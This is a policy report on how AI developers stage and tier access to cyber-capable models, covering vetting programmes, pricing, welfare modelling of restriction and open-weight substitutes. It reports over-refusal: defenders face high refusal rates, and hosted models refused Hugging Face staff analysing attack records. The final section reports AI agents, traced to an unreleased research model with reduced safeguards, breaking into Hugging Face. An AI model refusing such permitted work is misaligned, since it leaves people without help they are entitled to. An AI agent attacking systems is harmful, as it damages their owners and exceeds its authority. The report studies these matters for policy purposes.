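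The hope that society will adjust is the hardest to test. OpenAI wanted the nine months of GPT-2's release to help people learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more", but it is hard to tell whether they did. There is better evidence of adjustment for Glasswing. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Anthropic reported that many organisations outside the project had begun scanning their own code with public models. But this kind of adjustment requires people who know what to do, and a small business with no security staff could do little with nine weeks' warning except install updates.

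### Who gets in early

Early access can be worth a lot of money. Stripe, a payments company that tried Fable 5 before its release, reported that the model took a day to make a code change that would have taken a team more than two months. According to an antitrust analysis of the Glasswing coalition in ProMarket, Google could use Mythos Preview to secure its products while smaller competitors could not, which might leave those competitors more exposed once the public had the model. ProMarket also warned that courts might treat the coalition as a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies act together to shut others out. That charge would be harder to sustain if Anthropic alone chose the partners, because a company can usually pick its own customers.

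Anthropic replies that repairing widely used software protects the billions of people who depend on it. That is a good argument for shared code like Linux. Anthropic also promised to publish what it learned, and it gave qualifying customers' security teams the tools its partners had used. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, which kept them from using it to get ahead in unrelated businesses. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell cybersecurity, so the limit still let them use the model in their own business.

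The choice of partners also favoured firms that were already large and well connected. Several of the named partners or their parent companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, are now Anthropic shareholders. Anthropic therefore had financial ties to some of the partners it chose. This doesn't show favouritism, because any sensible list of companies that run the world's software would include most of these firms. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its partners, about 200 in all, were at most 0.2 percent of that number.

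Users of OpenAI's models made the same complaint that summer. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June and to the public on 9 July. In *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer asked how to get early access "without being a f500 or famous person", meaning a Fortune 500 company. Another user pointed out that the invited partners were the sort of customers with their own account representative.

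In April, Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to selling bomb shelters to people one has threatened to bomb (Hashim, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). Two months later, OpenAI was also choosing who got early access, though at the government's request and with officials approving each customer, according to The Information. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, OpenAI said "We believe in broad access" and promised a general release within weeks, a promise it kept. Forkast reported that OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

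People given early access to a model may hesitate to criticise the company that chose them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, noted that auditors might fear losing early access if they published unflattering results. Reviewers could have the same fear, because their audience wants to hear about a model before it can try it. The day before GPT-5.6 became public, early reviewers were praising its speed, creativity and mathematics, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter article about the flagship version, joked that people with early access posted their impressions "with the eerie coordination of an NDA being lifted".

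None of this proves that anyone held back criticism. The reviewers may have liked the model, and a fair test would compare what early users wrote while they needed an invitation with what they wrote once they didn't. Some outside testers have reported bad news. Middlebury's researchers showed how extremists could use GPT-2, and the UK institute reported its progress against Fable 5's safeguards. But both had been asked to look for problems, and neither depended on the developer for customers or readers. When Anthropic dropped its partners' confidentiality rules, it removed one obstacle to criticism but kept its power to choose who got the next model.

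The Stanford report proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not depend on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic made a similar suggestion in April, writing that an independent body might be the best home for work like Glasswing in the medium term. In October, security teams were still applying to Anthropic for access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

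## Different levels of access for different users

In a staged release, people wait different lengths of time for the same model. Companies also sort users into access tiers, which can last indefinitely. A tier determines which model its users get, with which safeguards, how much they can use it and at what price. Someone's tier depends mainly on the safeguards on the model, the user's identity, the price, the amount of computing the user gets, and the user's country. A qualified security researcher with plenty of money may still get only the ordinary version of a model because of where they live.

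### One model with two sets of safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered its most capable models in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. Flagged requests usually go to a less capable model. In the current version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Both are older than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work.

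Anthropic drew this line broadly because many requests are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help a professional or a criminal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the example of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos 5 was good at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Someone could use that skill to design a better therapy or a more dangerous virus, and a classifier often can't distinguish these aims from the request.

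Most people rarely notice the restrictions. In Anthropic's early data on Fable 5, more than 95 percent of sessions never fell back to the weaker model. Biologists may still have met the fallback in almost every session. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. The previous versions were further apart on a coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. The difference is much larger in hacking, because Fable 5's classifiers kept it from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive tasks.

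Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. Fable 5.1 could look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits, the code that turns a vulnerability into an attack. The cybersecurity classifiers interrupted people using it to program about 60 percent less often. The biology classifiers fired 85 percent less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, but requests for life sciences research and development still went to the Opus models.

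If Fable blocks someone's legitimate work, they can use the weaker answer or apply to the cybersecurity or life sciences verification programme. Applying is reasonable for a professional who needs the model every day, but it is a poor remedy for a student with a single question.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that its classifiers flag as distillation, in which a developer trains a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic argues that the resulting models could be released without proper safeguards, which is plausible. But the block also protects Anthropic from competitors, and Anthropic decides what counts as distillation.

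### Identity and vetting

Trusted access is a tier that gives vetted users capabilities the company blocks for everyone else. The two largest programmes are for cybersecurity. Anthropic reorganised its programme into three tiers in October 2026, as its *Cyber Verification Program* explains. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval adds |
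|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Mythos models for defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people each | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people each | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
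| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not from the flagship GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations doing advanced security research | Fewer refusals from Astra, and models trained for cybersecurity; the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

An individual applying to Anthropic's lowest tier must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs independent evidence of its work, such as a professional accreditation or a public credit for finding a flaw, and background checks for its staff. Those reviews should take two weeks but currently take longer because so many firms have applied. Anthropic and the US government together review every application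 for Specialized Access, and Anthropic sets no target date for a decision.

Approved users still face limits. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and by default it keeps records of these users' requests to look for abuse. Approval covers work on their own organisation's systems and, within the programme's rules, independent searches for flaws in other organisations' software. Users need separate approval to do security work for customers.

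OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals now need a paid plan and a security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to get a key, after which those without one would return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations apply separately and explain how they would use the models. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

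The difference between the two Daybreak tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared how often its models answered advanced requests, such as requests for help getting past a login system. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of them. With Blue access it answered 2.0 percent, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answered 95.0 percent. Blue barely changed the result because it removes the filters around the model, but the model is still trained to refuse. Blue mainly helps with defensive work, which this test did not cover.

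Much of the benefit for Red members is that GPT-5.6-Cyber does work that Sol can do but refuses. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports.

Biology programmes are less developed. OpenAI announced one alongside GPT-5 in 2025, offering a less restricted version to vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program had enrolled only its first participants when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and researchers can now apply. Approval for cybersecurity work does not lift the biology safeguards, so a laboratory that needs both kinds of access has to pass two reviews.

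Vetting sometimes keeps out people who should qualify. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company described passing the identity check but still being refused access. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic had admitted the researcher immediately. One anonymous account can't show how common such refusals are, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rules, which don't let support staff override a decision or reveal the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some Blue members because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee readmission.

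Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and gives organisations any lower tier they qualify for while it considers a higher one. These rules help people who can supply better evidence, but they do less for someone who was wrongly rejected despite good evidence, because the same company decides the new application. For now, that person's best option may be to apply to a competitor's programme.

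### Price

Anyone who can pay a developer's posted price gets the same model. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The output price is 68 percent lower than the one Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. Customers can pay twice the standard price for answers up to 2.5 times as fast.

Most individuals pay by subscription instead. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro each launched at $20 a month in 2023, and OpenAI added a $200 plan, ChatGPT Pro, in December 2024. A subscription does not always include the best model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on its paid plans but not its free one, and subscribers to Pro, the cheapest of these, must also buy usage credits to use it. Subscribers to the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos combined, after which they can buy credits or switch to another model.

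OpenAI also gives priority to paying customers. It gave GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak members on 3 September and planned to extend it to the paid Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Nobody reviews whether a person priced out of a model has a good use for it, though companies can choose to make exceptions. Anthropic gives free credits to some scientists and discounts a plan for research teams, and in August it set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. People who don't qualify for these programs have to pay or use a cheaper model.

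### Quantity of computing

Two people who pay the same price per token for the same model can get very different amounts of work from it. A user can tell Fable to spend more effort on a question, which usually improves the answer and costs more. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can also direct hundreds of copies of itself, or even more than a thousand, on one project. A customer with a large budget can use it that way for days, but a subscriber would quickly hit a usage limit.

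The heaviest known users include the developers' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of model time a day, measured at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Over 22 working days, that comes to:

$600 × 22 = $13,200 a month

A $200 monthly plan costs one sixty-sixth of the $13,200 that a researcher's monthly use would cost at OpenAI's prices to outside developers. But 66 overstates the difference in use, because a subscriber can usually get far more than $200 of model time at those prices. If the plan allowed $2,000 of use, for example, the researcher would be using 6.6 times as much as the subscriber. Their use would be equal only if the plan allowed $13,200 of use. The $13,200 is also not what OpenAI spends each month on a researcher's computing, since its prices to outside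 developers differ from its own costs.

At the 90th percentile, researchers used more than $7,000 a day, or $154,000 a month. That is 77 times as much as the same hypothetical subscriber, so the plan would need to be extremely generous to make up the difference. Even the median doesn't cover only elite scientists, because OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

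This gap is recent. In late March the median was $14 a day, according to the investor Tunguz, or about $308 over 22 working days, which someone on a $200 plan could probably have matched. By August the median had risen more than fortyfold. Part of the increase came from researchers giving agents longer tasks, and OpenAI does not claim that research sped up nearly as much.

Developers decide how to divide their computing power among staff, business customers and subscribers. A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait, pay more or use a smaller model. Someone who needs a thousand agents to test an idea but can't afford them has no equivalent of a verification programme. Free credits can help, but the developer chooses who gets them and how many.

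### Country

Companies and governments both decide which countries have access, and governments can overrule companies through measures such as export controls. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. It tells people in excluded regions that it can't approve them under its current requirements, though they can still use ChatGPT. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations while it worked with the US government on admitting others. Its October rules for the cybersecurity programme contain no country limit.

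A country limit is the hardest restriction for an excluded user to overcome. A rejected applicant can sometimes send better evidence, and someone short of money can apply for credits. But the security team at a hospital in an excluded country can't change the decision by proving that it is honest and competent. Its best hope is a product someone else has built on the restricted model, if the seller has permission to offer it there.

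### Gatekeepers of the security industry

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the two companies as a new centre of power. Security firms had competed mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also needed access to the best models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

Companies have a good reason to give some users more access than others. A professional security tester and a criminal hacker may send identical requests, so a classifier that reads only the request has to block both or help both. A company that also knows who is asking can help the tester, watch for abuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates on frontier models. Without trusted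 access, a company would have to leave those defenders blocked or remove the blocks for everyone.

Selective access is also good for business because, as Axios observed, it lets Anthropic and OpenAI sell powerful models while keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals. The companies therefore profit from a system in which customers need their approval, though this does not make the safety argument false. Under its earlier rules, OpenAI at least did not promise GPT-5.5-Cyber to anyone merely for signing a contract.

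The conflict of interest is greater with firms that sell security products. Since August, Anthropic's Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code for flaws. A security company that wants to sell a similar product built on Mythos must ask Anthropic to approve each product, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic has a safety reason for that rule, but it is still setting terms for its competitors. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies.

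### Differential access

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a more systematic way to choose users. Its *Asymmetry by Design* calls this differential access, which means deciding who gets AI's cybersecurity abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. IAPS complained that developers usually asked how criminals might misuse an ability but not which defenders could use it safely.

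It offers developers three options:

- **Promote access.** The developer opens a low-risk ability to everyone, perhaps by publishing the weights, and may pay important defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access.** The developer gives trusted users more than the public gets, with checks on identity and use. This suits abilities of medium risk, and some of higher risk.
- **Deny by default.** The developer admits only a few closely vetted defenders. IAPS reserves this for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the hacking power of a state.

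To choose among them, a developer first rates the model's skill in each area of cybersecurity from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is rated 5. The developer then sets a specific goal, such as finding flaws in widely used open-source code, and looks for defenders who could achieve it.

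IAPS judges those defenders by their criticality, which is how much others depend on them, and their maturity, which is how secure they are and how readily they could use the model. An operating-system maker like Microsoft scores high on both and should be among the first to get access. Many power and water companies should also be among the first because they are critical, but they would need extra help because they lack the staff to use a new model well. Independent security researchers come next, because they are skilled and their discoveries protect many others. A small business that has no security team and that few others depend on would wait.

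Anthropic has opened its Mythos models in roughly this order, and individual researchers have been able to apply only since October. But the IAPS scheme is guidance, not fixed rules, so two developers could give the same model the same rating and still set different limits on who gets access.

IAPS wants power and water companies to have priority, but it also wants every recipient of advanced abilities to meet basic security standards, which some of these companies may find difficult. Anthropic has the same problem. An organisation applying for Defense Access must confirm that it replaces its API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December it may not use long-lived keys at all. A bank can manage this easily, but a water company with one overworked technician may not, though it probably needs help more than the bank does. The rules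 are meant to stop a thief from breaking into an approved account and getting the unblocked model.

One solution is to give weaker organisations a model's results without giving them access to the model. IAPS suggested that a government or developer could keep a very capable model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar approach. Claude Security customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also helping other security companies build Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use. A water company, for example, wouldn't have to apply for access, but its staff would still have to install the repairs.

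In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, the security chief of the cybersecurity company Aisle, argues that restricting these models can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. IAPS acknowledged the same danger in its proposal. In Lawfare, its researchers later compared Anthropic's small group of partners with OpenAI's broader programme and concluded that neither company had a concrete plan for the organisations that most needed help. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, IAPS argues that governments are better placed to help with deployment, and that developers choose which defenders get access without seeing classified intelligence on who is most at risk.

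## Whether holding a model back protects those who wait

A company or government that keeps a powerful model from the public usually argues that the model can do serious harm, that restricting it delays the people who would do that harm, and that the delay is worth more than what everyone else loses by waiting. The argument holds only if all three claims are true. Even if a model is very dangerous, restricting it achieves little when the people most likely to misuse it already have another model that is just as capable.

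### How much harm a model could do

The best recent evidence concerns hacking. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on whether models can break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

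*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before.

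Progress since the spring had been fast. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, in only three of ten attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

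A real company would probably have been harder to break into. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model also attacked the same network in all 12 runs, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would succeed elsewhere.

AISI had also switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which OpenAI keeps on for the public. The result is therefore a strong reason to withhold the version without safeguards, but a weaker reason to withhold the model entirely, unless people can easily bypass the safeguards. It also doesn't show how much harm a model could do in other fields, such as biology.

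### Who has to wait

Restricting a model delays only people who lack an adequate substitute. An intelligence agency might steal the model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable foreign model. A small charity trying to secure its website has fewer options. Commey built a welfare model, which adds up the benefits and harms to society, to find out when restriction delays the wrong people.

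The welfare model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers have the money and skill to look for a substitute if an AI model is withheld. Opportunistic attackers would misuse the AI model only if they could get it easily. Dispersed defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who would use it for protection.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute, and that the waiting times are exponential. This means that the chance of finding one in the next month is always the same, however long someone has already waited. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of r a year, its average wait is 1/r years, and the share of the group that has one after t years is:

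1 − e^(−rt)

His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months for a substitute. After one year of restriction, 61 percent of the attackers (1 − e^(−0.95)) and 50 percent of the defenders (1 − e^(−0.70)) have one. If the developer had released the AI model at the start, everyone in both groups could have had it, so release adds access for the other 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders.

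| Group | Share with a substitute after a year of restriction | What release would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Dispersed defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

If the AI model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, release adds more for whichever group finds substitutes more slowly. In Commey's baseline, the model is somewhat more useful to sophisticated attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Multiplying by those values gives gains of 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders, so defenders stay only slightly ahead. Attackers gain more if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders.

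Commey also totals each group's future access, giving later years less weight. With his discount rate of 0.35 a year, a group under restriction keeps r/(r + 0.35) of the access that release would give it, where r is the group's yearly rate of gaining access. Sophisticated attackers keep 73 percent and defenders keep 67 percent. Restriction reduces access for both, but attackers keep a larger share whenever their rate is higher.

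### Whether defenders can finish in time

A defender-first window could improve those odds, because selected defenders would not have to search for a substitute. Commey counts the window as a success only if those defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

Let m be the rate at which defenders finish, s the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish in a tiny interval dx around time x is m·e^(−mx)·dx. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−sx). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance of success:

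∫₀ᵗ m·e^(−(m+s)x) dx = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The term in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders take three months on average, so that m = 4, and the window also lasts three months. With attackers at the baseline rate of 0.95:

4/4.95 × (1 − e^(−4.95 × 0.25)) = 0.808 × 0.710 ≈ 57%

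In another 14 percent of cases, attackers find a substitute first, and in the remaining 29 percent, the public release comes before either side has finished. A longer window therefore helps a good deal at first. A six-month window would raise the chance of success to 74 percent, but even an unlimited one could not raise it above 81 percent.

The defenders' speed matters more than the attackers' here. If attackers found substitutes twice as fast, the chance of success over three months would fall from 57 to 52 percent. If defenders worked half as fast, it would fall to 35 percent. The 57 percent is optimistic because it assumes a deployment rate of 4, the fastest Commey tested. His baseline of 2.5 gives 42 percent. At a rate of 4, about 81 percent of defenders would finish within five months, far more than the open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing managed.

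So the length of a head start is, on its own, a poor guide to whether it will work. In one of Commey's examples, defenders finish at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, so a full year's head start works only 11 percent of the time. He recommends tying defender-first releases to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of systems they protect.

### Which policy does best

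Commey compares four policies by adding up each one's benefits and subtracting its harms, including a one-time loss for irreversible releases. The harm grows more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders. All four baseline scores are negative, and only the differences between them matter.

| Policy | Who gets the AI model | Baseline score | Share of 2,048 scenarios in which it does best |
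|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Only users the developer admits, with no public release | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders first, then everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone at once, with safeguards that experts can remove | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Everyone at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Under Commey's baseline assumptions, delaying a model and then releasing it is slightly better than releasing it immediately with safeguards, even though sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Immediate release would help defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it would help opportunistic attackers most. The best delay is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he set.

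Safeguards improve the score of an open release even though skilled attackers can remove them. Commey assumes that they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make the AI model 13 percent less useful for defence. Whether safeguards are worth having depends on those two numbers, which developers could measure.

In a simpler version of the calculation, where harm rises in direct proportion to capability, faster substitution by attackers always strengthens the case for release over permanent control. Suppose first that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, and work out how much better control would be than release. Divide that by the total harm they could do with the AI model, and call the result θ. If θ lies between 0 and 1, release becomes the better policy once the attackers' rate exceeds:

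0.35 × θ/(1 − θ)

If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, which means an average wait of almost three years. If θ is 0.8, it is 1.4 a year, or an average wait of less than nine months. If attackers find substitutes at the baseline rate of 0.95 a year, release would be better when θ is 0.5 and control would be better when it is 0.8. There may also be no threshold, because control is always better if opportunists would do enough damage, and release is always better if its general benefits are large enough. The threshold usually falls as defenders become better at protecting one another, for example by repairing code that many organisations share.

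None of these rates come from measurements. Commey calls them illustrative, and they depend strongly on the ranges he chose. Controlled access did best in 7.7 percent of scenarios when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened them. The 43.6 percent for safeguarded open weights is therefore not the probability that publishing a real model's weights would be right. The results are especially sensitive to assumptions about opportunistic misuse. Controlled access did best in 2.5 percent of scenarios when such misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest.

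Deciding whether to hold a model back would require knowing how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how many people would attack only if a model were easy to get. Nobody has measured these well. Developers are also poor judges of the trade-off because they have money at stake. Commey notes that a company selling controlled access keeps the revenue whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so it may restrict too much. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard may release too much, because other people bear the harm from misuse.

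### Open-weight models as substitutes

Commey assumes that people find substitutes independently of one another, but the most visible source of substitutes is a developer publishing the weights of a comparable model, which anyone can download the same day. Opportunists can then get a substitute almost as easily as anyone else. If a cheap open-weight model already has an ability, releasing a restricted model with the same ability would add far less for opportunists than the nearly 100 points in his calculation. Restricting that ability delays hardly anyone, though a restriction could still delay most people when no open-weight model has the ability.

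It therefore matters how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open-weight model and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, both cover cybersecurity. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the models' scores more generally.

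| Measured by | Date in 2026 | What was compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | General scores | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed by July. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that the gap widened again. AISI's results also varied by test. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on The Last Ones, which requires a long series of steps, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

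Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, in which a leading company makes a breakthrough and others then work out how it was done and catch up. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and test each era's models on the benchmarks of the time. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model, though three eras allow only two comparisons. An open model that matches an era's first closed model may still trail the newest one, since the leading companies keep improving theirs in the meantime.

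OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag Epoch AI reported holds, an open-weight model will roughly match Astra's hacking ability around March or April 2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. But if the guess is right, a hospital still waiting for approval then will face attackers who can use a similarly capable model without it.

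An attacker's wait can also be shorter or longer than the lag between closed and open models. A spy agency that steals the weights of a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one, while a criminal may need months to get a newly published model working. Restricting access may itself lengthen the lag if developers of open-weight models catch up partly through distillation, because they will find it harder to copy a model that only a few vetted organisations can use.

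### Kimi K3 and the hardware it needs

People who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Moonshot offered hosted access immediately and published the weights 11 days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte of memory, the weights alone fill 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. By comparison, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, needs only one 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller version needs 16 gigabytes of memory.

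Few hospitals or small security firms own 64 AI chips, but they can rent time on someone else's. Companies such as Fireworks run open-weight models for paying customers. By August, Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled in late March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Customers who rent give up some of the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive. Moonshot keeps some control over who can sell such a service through its licence, though a criminal with enough chips can ignore it. TechInformed reports that the licence lets people use, alter and share the model but requires some hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

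*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest closed frontier models on cyber tasks. TechInformed noted that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. The agencies did not have to remove those safeguards, so an opportunistic attacker might not have to either.

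Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was weakest on long operations. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one set of long hacking tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks early in 2026, and Kimi K3 solved its first a few months later. But the best closed models were still much better at keeping an attack going and recovering from setbacks. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 differs from them less in cybersecurity knowledge than in how reliably it applies that knowledge.

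Part of Kimi K3's skill may have come from a closed model. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder argues that the cybersecurity results lend support to such allegations. If he is right, selling access to a frontier model helps competitors build a substitute, and blocking distillation makes that harder as well as protecting the seller's profits. The test results are only indirect evidence, though, because a model can also be weak at hacking for other reasons.

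### What openness gives people and what nobody can take back

Supporters of open weights think that too few companies and countries control AI, and that publishing models is one way to change this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this case in detail in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety research organisation, and at Z.AI, which makes the GLM models and so has a stake in the debate.

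Supporters of open weights argue that they let newcomers compete without paying to train a model from scratch, which weakens the hold of a few rich firms. People in poorer countries can adapt a model to languages that commercial developers neglect. A clinic can run it without sending patients' records abroad or relying on an internet connection. Researchers can inspect the model and check the developer's claims. Unlike users of a hosted model, people who have their own copy don't depend on a provider's terms.

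Open weights can also help defenders when hosted models refuse their requests. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff first tried to use hosted frontier models to examine more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the staff finished the work by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence private. He suggests that hospitals, power companies and other critical organisations prepare an open-weight model for such emergencies, or arrange in advance for a hosted provider to lift its blocks.

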